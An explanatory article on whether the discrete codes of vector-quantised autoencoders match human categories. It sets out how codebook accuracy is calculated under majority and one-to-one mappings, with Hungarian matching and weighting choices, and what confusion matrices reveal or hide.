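# Do learned codebooks match human concepts? Codebook accuracy, confusion matrices and their limits

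## What is a learned codebook, and what would it mean for its codes to match human concepts?

A learned codebook is a finite list of vectors, learned during training, from which a neural network must select when it represents an input. Each entry is called a code and is identified by its index, so a network with a codebook of size K = 10 has ten symbols for whatever it encodes. These symbols resemble a small human vocabulary, and researchers have asked whether they match human concepts. For example, if a network learns from pictures of handwritten digits, without information about which digit each picture shows, does code 7 end up standing for one particular digit? To find out, researchers compare the codes with labels, the human-defined categories of the inputs, which are not used in training.

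### From an autoencoder to a codebook

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. One half, the encoder, turns an input x, such as an image, into a much shorter list of numbers z. The other half, the decoder, receives only z and produces a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since z is too short to hold every pixel, the decoder can reconstruct the image well only if z holds the features that account for most of it.

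In a plain autoencoder the numbers in z can take any value. Two images of the same digit give two slightly different vectors, and nothing marks where one kind of image ends and the next begins. Vector quantisation removes that freedom by putting a codebook between the two halves. The standard design is the VQ-VAE, short for vector-quantised variational autoencoder, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. The encoder outputs z as before. The network then measures the distance from z to every code e₁, …, e_K and selects the nearest:

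k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

The vector e_k replaces z, and the decoder rebuilds the input from e_k.

Suppose a codebook has three codes in the plane, e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (4, 0) and e₃ = (0, 3), and the encoder outputs z = (3, 1). The distances from z to the codes are about 3.2, 1.4 and 3.6, so the index is 2 and the decoder receives (4, 0). An encoder output of (3.5, −1) would give the same index and the same reconstruction, so whatever distinguished the two inputs is lost.

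A choice among K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, so K limits how much information each choice can carry. In one of their image models, van den Oord and colleagues used 512 codes, or 9 bits per choice. They described each 128 × 128 colour image by a 32 × 32 grid of choices, which cuts the number of bits by a factor of about 43. Each choice of code in that model belongs to one position in the grid, so we should not expect a single code to mean "fox". Comparing codes with labels makes sense only where a code and a label cover the same piece of the input, such as one digit in a phone number or one note in a melody.

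Training runs into a snag at the nearest-code step. Networks learn from gradients, which describe how a small change in each number would alter the error, and a small change in z usually leaves the nearest code as it was. Taken literally, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the encoder learns nothing from the reconstruction. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator: copy the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as though no replacement had happened. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (2026) gives the trick in one line, feeding the decoder

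z + sg(e_k − z)

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, leaves a value as it is but makes training treat it as a constant. On the way forward z cancels and the decoder gets e_k. On the way back the bracket counts as fixed, so the gradient reaches z unaltered.

This copy bypasses the codes themselves, which therefore need a loss term of their own. The full objective is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg(e_k)‖²

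(The 2017 paper writes the reconstruction term as a log-likelihood and omits the minus sign that minimising requires.) The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder output towards the chosen code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing while the codes lagged behind. In the example above, both squared distances equal 2, so with β = 0.25, the value van den Oord and colleagues used throughout, the pull on the encoder is a quarter as strong as the pull on the code. Several later systems drop the codebook loss and set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this keeps the code near the centre of its cluster.

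This objective uses no labels. Each code comes to cover a region of encoder outputs that can be decoded the same way with little added error, and researchers have to check in each trained network whether that region matches a human category. An index such as 5 "has no intrinsic meaning", as Liu (2026) writes in *Probing the Latent World*, so they have to look at which inputs produce it.

### Content and style

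Most inputs belong to several human categories at once. A handwritten 8 in red ink is both an 8 and red, and the note A on a clarinet has both a pitch and an instrument. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the digit and the pitch content, which is what is being communicated, and the ink colour and the instrument style, which is how it is rendered. This division follows what people care about when they communicate. For example, a copied phone number is wrong if an 8 becomes a 9, but it is still correct if it was written with a different pen.

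The division is less obvious for a codebook. Wu and colleagues built a set of images with ten digits in eight ink colours, which makes 80 combinations. Ten codes cannot cover them all, and reconstruction error alone does not determine which information to drop. A wrong colour spoils every pixel of the stroke, whereas a 9 in place of an 8 spoils only part of it, so a codebook of colours might well give a lower error. Its codes would match the colour labels perfectly but would not match the digit labels at all, so anyone claiming a match has to specify which labels they mean. Wu and colleagues' V3 method deals with this problem by sending style to the decoder in a separate continuous vector, so that the codes can represent content.

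### Four relations between codes and labels

Suppose a test set contains 100 images each of the digits 1, 8 and 9. The letters a to d stand for code indices, so they aren't confused with the digits.

| Relation | Images of 1 | Images of 8 | Images of 9 | Codes with no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (K = 3) | 100 in a | 100 in b | 100 in c | none |
| Split label (K = 4) | 60 in a, 40 in d | 100 in b | 100 in c | none |
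| Merged code (K = 2) | 100 in a | 100 in b | 100 in b | none |
| Unused code (K = 4) | 100 in a | 100 in b | 100 in c | d |

In a one-to-one match, each label has its own code and every code has a label. A label is split when its inputs are spread over two or more codes. For example, upright 1s might go to a and slanted 1s to d. A code is merged when it receives inputs from two or more labels, as b does with 8 and 9. A code is unused when it receives no inputs, or almost none.

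A perfect one-to-one match requires as many codes as labels. With fewer codes, at least two labels must share one. If there are more codes than labels, either some label is split between codes or some code goes unused. In an early comparison with speech sounds, van den Oord and colleagues had 128 codes for 41 phonemes, so the whole codebook could not match the phonemes one to one. Equal numbers don't guarantee a match either. If labels 8 and 9 share code b in a codebook of three, then code c is either unused or covers part of a label that already has another code.

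All of these departures occur in practice, often in the same codebook. Wu and colleagues report a "near one-to-one alignment" between codes and human categories, but concede that images of 8 and 9 may be assigned the same code. Liu fitted eight codes to the internal vectors of a video model and found that three of the codes were idle. Idle codes follow fairly directly from the training procedure, because the codebook loss moves only the code closest to an encoder output. A code that starts far from all the encoder outputs is never the closest, so it never moves. *VP-VAE* (2026) describes the severe form, codebook collapse, in which a large share of the codes becomes inactive.

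Some of these departures are more serious than others for someone who wants to read the codes. An unused code wastes capacity but doesn't mislead the reader. A split label makes the dictionary longer, because the reader has to know that both a and d mean 1. A merged code loses information, because the reader can't learn from any dictionary whether b was an 8 or a 9. Split labels cause more trouble for someone who wants to insert a code to make the decoder draw a 1. They have to choose between a and d, and the choice may also affect the slant of the 1.

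### Why a match would matter

Researchers commonly find out what a network represents by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the weaknesses of this method in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. A high score shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe may also compute the property itself from other features, or even fit noise. Researchers guard against this by retraining the probe on random labels and subtracting the resulting score from the original, but the results always depend partly on the probe.

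If codes matched labels, the probe would be unnecessary. For example, if a network passed phone numbers through ten codes, one per digit, it would represent each number as a row of indices that anyone could read with a ten-line table. Compiling the table would still take some labelled examples, but a table that small can compute almost nothing itself, which is also a reason to prefer small codebooks. Wu and colleagues deliberately use small codebooks, noting that the large ones common in earlier work are hard to interpret.

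In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) also argue for codes, comparing them with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned features. Sparse autoencoders tend to split a concept across many features, and the analyst has to pick thresholds or combinations of features to isolate it. The paper argues that a single discrete code should be easier to interpret because people reason in discrete categories. This argument is only half convincing. A code is either selected or not, so no threshold is needed, but the nearest-code rule doesn't stop a concept from splitting across several codes.

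A code's readability also doesn't show that the network uses it as its label suggests, but swapping codes can test this directly. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserted codebooks into a small language model that had learned to predict the moves of an artificial machine with 100 states. Some codes picked out individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's across the model's feedforward layers shifted its predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing one layer alone had much less effect. So that model did use the codes as their labels suggested, though the effect depended on changing several layers together.

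### Carrying information and being a label

Discussions of learned codes often conflate two claims. The first is that codes carry information about labels, so knowing the code changes your best estimate of the label. The second is that each code is a label, in the one-to-one sense of the table. With two or more labels, the second claim implies the first, but not the reverse.

A code can be statistically associated with a digit and still match it poorly. Suppose the 300 images are split among three codes, so that each code has 40 images of a different digit and 30 of each of the other two. Guessing each code's most common digit would be right 40% of the time, compared with 33% without the code. With enough images, that difference would be statistically significant, but no one would call a code "the code for 8" when only 40% of its images are 8s.

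Liu's video codebook comes close to this. Archery clips fall almost wholly on code 5, while marching clips are about 70% code 5, 20% code 4 and 10% code 3. The distributions differ, so the codes carry some information about the action, but code 5 is the most common code for every action in the study. The significance levels deserve little weight because the sample is small, at nine or ten videos per action, and the tests, as Liu concedes, treat patches of the same video as independent. Still, the example illustrates why a difference in code frequencies between actions doesn't establish that the codes represent actions.

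Codes can also carry a lot of information about phonemes without matching them one to one. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) examined the first codebook of Mimi, a system that compresses speech into codes, in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*. On average, a code's most common phoneme accounts for about 89% of its uses, so the code is a strong clue to the sound. However, a phoneme's most common code accounts for only about 39% of that phoneme's occurrences, and each phoneme spreads over the equivalent of six codes. These figures come from two sentences, which limits the range of contexts in which any code could appear. They suggest that the codes are split labels, which a reader could still use to identify sounds, but not an inventory of phonemes. The score also depends on what kind of match is claimed. *DiscoPhon* (2026), a benchmark for speech units, reports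 substantially worse results when every unit must take a different phoneme, because some units then have to stand for sounds they represent poorly.

Two other problems can remain even when the counts look good. First, van den Oord and colleagues point out that the meaning of a code may depend on the codes before it, as the sound of a letter depends on its neighbours. A table that counts codes one at a time could then miss some of the label information in the full sequence. Second, a code may match a concept only because it tracks something correlated with that concept. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe may predict a word's grammatical category merely because the activations identify the word. Similarly, if every 8 in a collection happened to be red, a code for red ink would look like a perfect code for 8.

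The weaker claim requires only that label shares differ between codes by more than chance. The stronger claim requires the counts to show that codes predict labels and labels predict codes, on inputs where content and style vary independently.

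## How is codebook accuracy calculated?

Codebook accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label when each code is translated into a label. To calculate it, researchers encode a labelled test set, count how often each code occurs with each label, map the codes to labels, and compare the results with the true labels. The main difficulty is choosing the mapping, because there are several reasonable ways to derive it from the counts. In the example below, the same codes score 86%, 90% or 95%, depending on the method.

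### Encoding and counting

Researchers calculate codebook accuracy after training, when the encoder and codebook are fixed. They pass each labelled input through the encoder and record the index of the selected code next to the label. The calculation doesn't use the decoder. In Wu and colleagues' phone-number data, the test set is 10,000 of the 100,000 images. Each image has ten digits, so the test set gives 100,000 pairs of code and label.

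Networks without a codebook need an extra step to produce codes. For example, *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) evaluates a model with continuous vectors by running k-means on the vectors of 2,048 test inputs and using the cluster numbers as codes. K-means is an algorithm that groups nearby vectors into a chosen number of clusters. The model's score depends partly on how well k-means clusters the vectors, so the paper runs it from ten starting points and keeps the tightest clustering.

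Let n(k, y) be the number of inputs with code k and label y, and let N be the total number of inputs. A single pass through the pairs fills a table with these counts. Here is the table for a made-up test set of 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and a codebook of ten codes, A to J. Empty cells are zero.

| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
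| A | | | | | | | | | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| B | | 60 | | | | | | | | | 60 |
| C | | 40 | | | | | | | | | 40 |
| D | 100 | | | | | | | | | | 100 |
| E | | | 100 | | | | | | | | 100 |
| F | | | | 100 | | | | | | | 100 |
| G | | | | | 100 | | | | | | 100 |
| H | | | | | | 100 | | | | | 100 |
| I | | | | | | | 100 | | | | 100 |
| J | | | | | | | | 100 | | | 100 |

Seven digits each have a clean code. The digits 8 and 9 share the merged code A. The digit 1 is a split label, with 60 images in code B and 40 in code C.

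*Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) points out that it would be a mistake to use ordinary classification accuracy, which would check how often code 7 coincides with the digit 7, because a code's index has no meaning of its own.

### The majority mapping

The simplest translation gives each code the label it occurs with most often:

m(k) = argmax_y n(k, y)

An input counts as correct if its label is m(k), so each code contributes the largest number in its row:

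majority accuracy = (1/N) Σₖ max_y n(k, y)

In the example, codes D to J map to their own digits and contribute 700 correct images. Codes B and C both map to 1 and contribute 60 and 40 correct images, respectively. Code A is tied between 8 and 9, and 100 of its 200 images are correct whichever digit it gets. The total is 700 + 60 + 40 + 100 = 900 correct images out of 1,000, so the accuracy is 90%.

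Splitting digit 1 across two codes does not lower accuracy here, because two codes may share a label. All the errors come from the merged code. The tie also makes the per-digit results partly arbitrary, because either every 8 or every 9 counts as an error, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

Researchers who sort words into parts of speech without labels have used this mapping for years. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) calls it "1-Many" and notes as a weakness that only the most frequent label in each cluster affects the score. For example, a code with 60 images of 1 and 40 of 7 contributes as much to majority accuracy as a code with 60 images of 1 and 40 spread over the other nine digits, even though only the first code narrows the answer to two digits.

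### The one-to-one mapping

A stricter translation requires every code to take a different label. With as many codes as labels, such a mapping is a permutation π, which pairs each code k with a label π(k). Researchers choose the permutation that gives the most agreement:

one-to-one accuracy = (1/N) max_π Σₖ n(k, π(k))

One-to-one accuracy can never exceed majority accuracy, because the majority mapping uses the largest number in every row, while the one-to-one mapping has to use numbers that are all in different columns.

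Ten codes and ten digits allow 10! = 3,628,800 permutations, but here most of the work is easy. Codes D to J each have a digit that no other code receives, so the best mapping pairs them with those digits and gets 700 images right. That leaves codes A, B and C for the digits 1, 8 and 9, which allows six pairings:

- If B takes 1, then A takes 8 or 9 and C takes the other. Both versions get 60 + 100 + 0 = 160 images right.
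- If C takes 1, then A takes 8 or 9 and B takes the other. Both versions get 40 + 100 + 0 = 140 right.
- If A takes 1, no image is right in either version.

The best total is 700 + 160 = 860, so the accuracy is 86%. This total is 40 lower than under the majority mapping because the 40 images of 1 in code C no longer count as correct. Code C has to take 8 or 9, although it contains no images of either. A one-to-one mapping can therefore give a code a label that matches none of its images, so it's a mistake to read the list of pairs as a dictionary without looking at the counts.

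### Solving the assignment problem

Finding the best permutation in general is known as the linear assignment problem. *Normalised clustering accuracy* writes it as a linear programme. Let x(k, y) be 1 if code k is paired with label y and 0 if it isn't. The task is then to

maximise Σₖ Σ_y n(k, y) x(k, y)

subject to Σ_y x(k, y) = 1 for every code and Σₖ x(k, y) = 1 for every label. The two constraints say that each code gets one label and each label gets one code.

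The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves this problem without trying every permutation. It minimises total cost, and we want to maximise the total count, so for codes A, B and C we can set the cost of each pairing to 100 minus its count. The three numbers in each cell below are the costs for digits 1, 8 and 9.

| Code | Starting costs | After subtracting each row's minimum | After the adjustment |
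|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 140, 0, 0 |
| B | 40, 100, 100 | 0, 60, 60 | 0, 20, 20 |
| C | 60, 100, 100 | 0, 40, 40 | 0, 0, 0 |

The algorithm first subtracts each row's smallest cost from every cell in that row. Every complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row, so this lowers the cost of all pairings equally and leaves the best one unchanged. It then does the same for the columns, which has no effect here because every column already contains a zero. No cost is negative, so any complete pairing that uses only zeros must be the best.

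No complete pairing of zeros exists yet, because B and C both have their only zero under digit 1. The algorithm covers all the zeros with as few lines as possible, here one through row A and one through column 1. The smallest uncovered entry is 40, so the algorithm subtracts 40 from the uncovered rows, B and C, and adds 40 to the covered column, digit 1. Again, this changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount. Code C now has zeros under 8 and 9, so pairing B with 1, A with 8 and C with 9 uses only zeros. Swapping 8 and 9 between A and C gives an equally good solution. With a larger table, the algorithm repeats the adjustment until a complete pairing of zeros appears.

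The standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of codes. Fränti (2026) notes in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that this is rarely a problem, since there are usually far fewer clusters than data points, and that a later variant is much faster when most of the table is empty. Researchers call a library function to run the algorithm. For example, *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* passes the negated counts to a routine in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

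Some researchers instead use a greedy procedure, which matches one code at a time and never revises its choices, so the result can depend on the order of the codes. If code C comes before code B in the example, C takes digit 1, B is left with a digit it never receives, and the accuracy falls to 84%. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* used a greedy version of the one-to-one mapping, so the term "one-to-one accuracy" doesn't fully specify how a score was calculated.

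The algorithm can also maximise a different quantity. *Hangul Fonts Dataset* (2019) pairs clusters with labels by their overlap ratio, which is the number of inputs that have both the cluster and the label, divided by the number that have at least one of them. This often gives the same pairing as the raw counts, as in the ten-digit example. But suppose that code P has 100 images of 8 and 45 of 9, while code Q has 45 images of 8 and none of 9. Pairing P with 8 and Q with 9 gets 100 of the 190 images right, and the overlap ratios add up to 0.53. Pairing P with 9 and Q with 8 gets only 90 right, but the ratios add up to 0.62. Maximising overlap would therefore give the second pairing and an accuracy of 47% instead of 53%.

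When there are more codes than labels, some codes are left without a label. *Deep Image Category Discovery using a Transferred Similarity Function* (2016) counts every input in such a cluster as an error. Fränti describes an equivalent fix, adding empty dummy clusters until both sides have the same number. For example, if 8 and 9 had separate codes and digit 1 were still split, the codebook would have eleven codes. The majority accuracy would be 100%, but the one-to-one accuracy would be 96%, because the 40 images in the smaller code for 1 would all count as errors.

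### Weighting the score

Both formulas divide the number of correct images by the number of images, so every image counts equally. A researcher could also calculate the share of correct images within each code and then average over the codes:

unweighted average = (1/K) Σₖ max_y n(k, y) / n(k)

where n(k) is the number of images with code k. The table below puts the three calculations side by side.

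| Code | Images | Majority label | Correct | Share correct | One-to-one label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to J | 700 | own digit | 700 | 100% each | own digit | 700 |
| A | 200 | 8 | 100 | 50% | 8 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 1 | 60 | 100% | 1 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 40 | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Result | 1,000 | | 90% | 95% on average | | 86% |

Nine codes have a share of 100% and one has 50%, so the average is 9.5/10 = 95%. This is higher than the majority accuracy because code A holds a fifth of the images but gets only a tenth of the weight. Merged codes tend to be large because they cover several labels, so an average over codes tends to understate the errors they cause. The researcher also has to decide how to treat unused codes, whose share correct is zero divided by zero. With an eleventh, unused code, the average would stay at 95% if the researcher left it out but drop to 86.4% if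 they counted its share as zero.

Accuracy can also be averaged over labels. This gives the same result in the ten-digit example, where all digits are equally common. Real collections are often unbalanced. Wu and colleagues also use photographs of house numbers, where 0, 1 and 2 are common and 8 and 9 are rare. Suppose the example had only 10 images each of 8 and 9, and 820 images in total. The majority accuracy would rise to 810/820, or 98.8%, and the one-to-one accuracy to 770/820, or 93.9%, even though the network would confuse 8 and 9 as completely as before. The averages over labels would still be 90% and 86%.

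Fränti recommends ordinary accuracy if all data points should matter equally, and a measure normalised by cluster size if they shouldn't. I expect most readers asking whether codes match human concepts to care about digits rather than images, which favours averaging accuracy across labels when the test set is unbalanced.

### From clustering accuracy to codebook accuracy

The one-to-one score is older than learned codebooks. Data clustering researchers call it clustering accuracy, or ACC. In *Clustering accuracy*, Fränti and Sieranoja (2024) trace the score to a 2000 paper on document clustering by Slonim and Tishby. They suggest that it became popular because of its intuitive name and freely available MATLAB code.

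Deep clustering papers, in which a neural network learns a representation of the data and an algorithm then groups the data using it, adopted the same measure. *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (2015) set the number of clusters to the number of categories and reported the highest accuracy over all one-to-one mappings between clusters and categories. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its method scored 84.3%, compared with 53.5% for k-means. *Deep Discriminative Latent Space for Clustering* (2018) used the same evaluation and wrote out the assignment problem with its row and column constraints.

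Many papers that report clustering accuracy never define it. Fränti and Sieranoja collected 60 papers from 2021 that presented or used clustering methods. Of the 26 that reported clustering accuracy, nine cited a source and only eight tried to define it. Papers still use the name for different calculations. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses Hungarian matching when there are as many clusters as classes, but uses a majority mapping for one of the methods it compares, and calls both results ACC. On the ten-digit table, that difference alone would change the score by four percentage points.

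The choice of measure may not matter much to someone who only wants to rank methods, because Fränti and Sieranoja observe that the ranking usually stays the same. It matters more for codebooks, where the question is how close a particular set of codes comes to a one-to-one match.

Wu and colleagues introduced the term "content codebook accuracy" for their V3 method. They align codes to labels "by their distributions" and then calculate the accuracy. This wording fits every calculation in this section. The distributions could be those of labels within each code, which suggests a majority mapping, or the whole table could be used to find a one-to-one mapping. If they are instead the distributions of codes within each label, each digit would get its most common code, and the example would score 96% because only the 40 images of 1 in code C would be wrong. The definition also omits how to weight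 codes or labels.

The way Wu and colleagues draw their confusion matrices is a clue to how they calculated codebook accuracy. They count how often each label falls into each code, then permute the codes until the table resembles an identity matrix, with its large numbers on the diagonal. With ten codes and ten digits, that amounts to a one-to-one mapping. However, this describes how they made a figure, and they may have calculated the score differently.

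The results for larger codebooks, however, suggest that the published accuracies are probably majority accuracies, at least for codebooks with more codes than labels. In one version of the paper, V3 and a competing method, each with 40 codes, both score 1.000 on the ten digits. Under a one-to-one mapping, a perfect score would require both networks to leave exactly 30 codes unused, which seems unlikely, particularly since Wu and colleagues restart codes that fall out of use when they train on these images. Under a majority mapping, all 40 codes could be in use, as long as none of them mixed digits. The paper links to public code. If that includes the scoring routine, running it on the ten-digit table would show which rule was used, because the candidate rules give different results.

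### What a report of the number should state

A codebook accuracy is only interpretable if the reader knows how the researchers made these choices:

- The mapping rule. For a majority mapping, this includes whether codes choose labels or labels choose codes. For a one-to-one mapping, it includes whether the pairing is optimal or greedy, and whether it maximises counts or some other overlap.
- The weighting, by input, by code or by label.
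- The codebook size, the number of labels, and the treatment of unused codes and codes left without a label.
- The label frequencies. In the Reuters news collection used in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, the largest of four categories contains 43% of the stories, so a single code for everything would already score 43%.
- The data behind the mapping. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) derives its many-to-one mapping from training data and scores it on separate test data.
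- The choice of training run. *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* reports the best of nine settings, while Wu and colleagues average the three checkpoints that did best on validation data. *Invariant Information Clustering* shows how much this can matter. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the output that its own training loss selected scored 61.7%, but the average over outputs was 57.6%.

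For the worked example, an adequate report would be: "One-to-one accuracy was 86%, using an optimal pairing by counts. All ten codes were in use, and the ten digits were equally common. We used the same 1,000 images, weighted equally, for both mapping and scoring." Publishing the table of counts as well would let readers calculate the other versions of accuracy.

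## What does the confusion matrix show that a single accuracy hides?

A confusion matrix is the table of counts n(k, y) from which researchers calculate codebook accuracy. The accuracy uses at most one number from each row. The other numbers show which labels share a code, which labels spread over several codes, and whether the errors involve two digits or all ten. Two codebooks with the same accuracy can differ in all these respects.

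### Building and drawing the matrix

Researchers usually draw the matrix as a heatmap, with darker cells for higher counts, but they differ on what goes in the rows. Wu and colleagues put codes in the rows and labels in the columns. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier, 2025) puts phonemes in the rows and codes in the columns. A row with two dark cells is a merged code in the first layout but a split label in the second, so it helps to check the axes first. In the tables below, each row is a code.

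Speech also needs a different way of counting because phonemes vary in length. Labrak and colleagues use codes that each cover 20 milliseconds, so they measure how long each code overlaps with each phoneme. A code that spans two phonemes adds to the cells for both, so even ideal codes would leave some small values in the wrong cells.

Code indices are arbitrary, so even a perfect match looks like a random scatter of dark cells at first. Researchers reorder the rows to bring the largest counts onto the diagonal, which changes no count. Here is the ten-digit example after reordering:

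| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | | | | | | | | | |
| B | | 60 | | | | | | | | |
| E | | | 100 | | | | | | | |
| F | | | | 100 | | | | | | |
| G | | | | | 100 | | | | | |
| H | | | | | | 100 | | | | |
| I | | | | | | | 100 | | | |
| J | | | | | | | | 100 | | |
| A | | | | | | | | | 100 | 100 |
| C | | 40 | | | | | | | | |

The diagonal adds up to 860 of the 1,000 images, which gives the one-to-one accuracy of 86%. The two filled cells off the diagonal correspond to the two faults. Row A has two filled cells, so A is a merged code. Column 1 has two filled cells, in rows B and C, so 1 is a split label.

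This order leaves code C at the bottom, far from B. Moving C directly below B would make the split easier to spot, but it would also push the rows beneath it off the diagonal. A matrix with more codes than labels has no true diagonal anyway, so researchers sort the codes by label instead. The matrix then looks like a staircase, with a step several rows high for each label.

### Two codebooks with 90% accuracy

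The majority accuracy of this codebook is 90%. The codebook below, with codes a to j, has the same accuracy on the same images.

| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 10 | | | | | | | | |
| b | | 90 | 10 | | | | | | | |
| c | | | 90 | 10 | | | | | | |
| d | | | | 90 | 10 | | | | | |
| e | | | | | 90 | 10 | | | | |
| f | | | | | | 90 | 10 | | | |
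| g | | | | | | | 90 | 10 | | |
| h | | | | | | | | 90 | 10 | |
| i | | | | | | | | | 90 | 10 |
| j | 10 | | | | | | | | | 90 |

In the second codebook, every code has a clear main digit, but one image in ten belongs to the next digit along. In the first, all the errors come from a single code. Someone reading a phone number from the first codebook's codes would know that D always means 0 and that A could be 8 or 9, so they would know which digits to check. With the second codebook, they could tell 8 from 9 most of the time, but any digit might be wrong and they couldn't tell which from the codes.

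The two codebooks would also need different repairs. The first has to separate one pair of digits, and it could free a code for this by assigning every 1 to code B. The second would need small improvements across all the digits.

Reporting one-to-one accuracy as well would distinguish these two codebooks, because the first scores 86% on that measure and the second 90%. But if the first codebook sent every 1 to B and left C unused, both codebooks would score 90% on both measures. Their confusion matrices would still differ, because the first codebook would still confuse 8 and 9 completely.

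### Dividing by code or by label

Many heatmaps show shares instead of counts. Dividing each cell by its row total gives the share of a code's inputs that carry each label, while dividing by the column total gives the share of a label's inputs that receive each code. Row shares help predict the label from the code, and column shares help predict the code from the label. The same faults look different in the two versions. The last two rows of this table show hypothetical codes that aren't in the ten-digit example.

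| Pattern | Counts | Divided by code total | Divided by label total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code (D) | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Merged code (A) | 100 and 100 in one row | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Split label (1) | 60 and 40 in one column | 100% and 100% | 60% and 40% |
| Unused code | 0 throughout the row | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 0% throughout the row |
| Code with one image | 1 | 100% | about 1% |

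Dividing by each code's total turns the merged code's cells grey and leaves the split label's cells fully dark. Dividing by each label's total does the opposite. A reader who looks only for grey cells will therefore miss one of the two faults, so it is safer to count the filled cells in each row and column.

Dividing each count by the number of images with that label helps when some labels are rare. If the test set had only 10 images each of 8 and 9, the cells for code A would be a tenth as dark as the cells for most other codes in a heatmap of counts, and it would be easy to overlook that code A merges the two digits. Dividing by label makes its cells as dark as the others.

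Dividing by code removes the row totals, so a code that occurs once looks as reliable as one that occurs a hundred times. Row totals can vary a lot. In *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026), a VQ-VAE with ten codes, trained on the MNIST digits, assigned 1.0% of 10,000 test images to its rarest code and 31.9% to its most common. MNIST has about the same number of images of each digit, so the most common code must have included images of at least three digits. After division by code, the rows for these two codes would have the same total. Printing the number of inputs beside each row avoids the problem.

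The row totals also help to identify codes that are almost unused. The usual summary is the utilisation rate, the share of codes in use, but *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) counts a code as used if even one input selects it. For this reason, *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) argues that the rate can't measure how far a codebook has collapsed, and adds perplexity:

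perplexity = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of inputs with code k. Perplexity equals K if all codes are equally common and 1 if a single code receives everything. The ten-digit example has a perplexity of 9.3 out of a possible 10. If one code had 991 of the 1,000 images and the other nine had one each, the utilisation rate would still be 100%, but the perplexity would be 1.07. Labrak and colleagues divide perplexity by the number of codes to get a percentage, and report 91.9% for 250 codes fitted to HuBERT, a speech network, on clean recordings. None of these figures uses labels, so a codebook can have perfect perplexity and match nothing.

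### How reordering can flatter a weak match

Reordering the rows to put as many images as possible on the diagonal gives the most favourable view of the same data. With ten codes and ten labels, the diagonal holds a tenth of the images on average across all row orders, whatever the counts are. The best order puts at least that many there, and usually more, even if the codes are random.

The colour scale can exaggerate the effect. In the earlier codebook with 40% accuracy, each of three codes had 40 images of one digit and 30 of each of the other two, so after reordering, the diagonal cells contain 40 and the others 30. If the scale runs from white at the lowest value in the table to black at the highest, as it does by default in common plotting software, the heatmap will show a black diagonal on a white background, just as it would for a perfect match. A scale that starts at zero would show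 all nine cells in fairly similar greys.

Sorting many codes by their most common label produces a diagonal staircase by construction, because every row has a largest cell and sorting lines those cells up. Labrak and colleagues point to a "clear diagonal pattern" in their heatmaps as evidence that codes specialise in particular phonemes. But K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so a diagonal would appear only after someone had arranged the codes. Better evidence is how dark the diagonal is compared with the rest of its column, and Labrak and colleagues do describe the cells away from it as sparse.

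A simple check is to choose the row order using half of the test set and draw the matrix from the other half. The diagonal will remain if the match is real and mostly disappear if it came from chance.

### Codes against labels, or predictions against labels

Researchers sometimes draw a confusion matrix after mapping the codes to labels, so its rows are predicted labels instead of codes, which changes what the reader can see. The table below gives the counts for the digits 1, 8 and 9 in the ten-digit example, with the tie for code A resolved in favour of 8. Each cell lists the counts for images of 1, 8 and 9, in that order.

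| Predicted label | After majority mapping | After one-to-one mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 40, 0, 0 |

The majority mapping assigns both B and C to 1 and adds their rows together, which hides the split of 1 across two codes. All ten codes are in use, but the row for 9 is blank and looks like an unused code. It is blank because A is mapped to 8, which leaves no code mapped to 9.

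The one-to-one mapping keeps the rows separate when there are as many codes as labels, but the table now seems to show the network misclassifying 40 images of 1 as 9. These are the images in code C, which was assigned 9 because it was the only label left.

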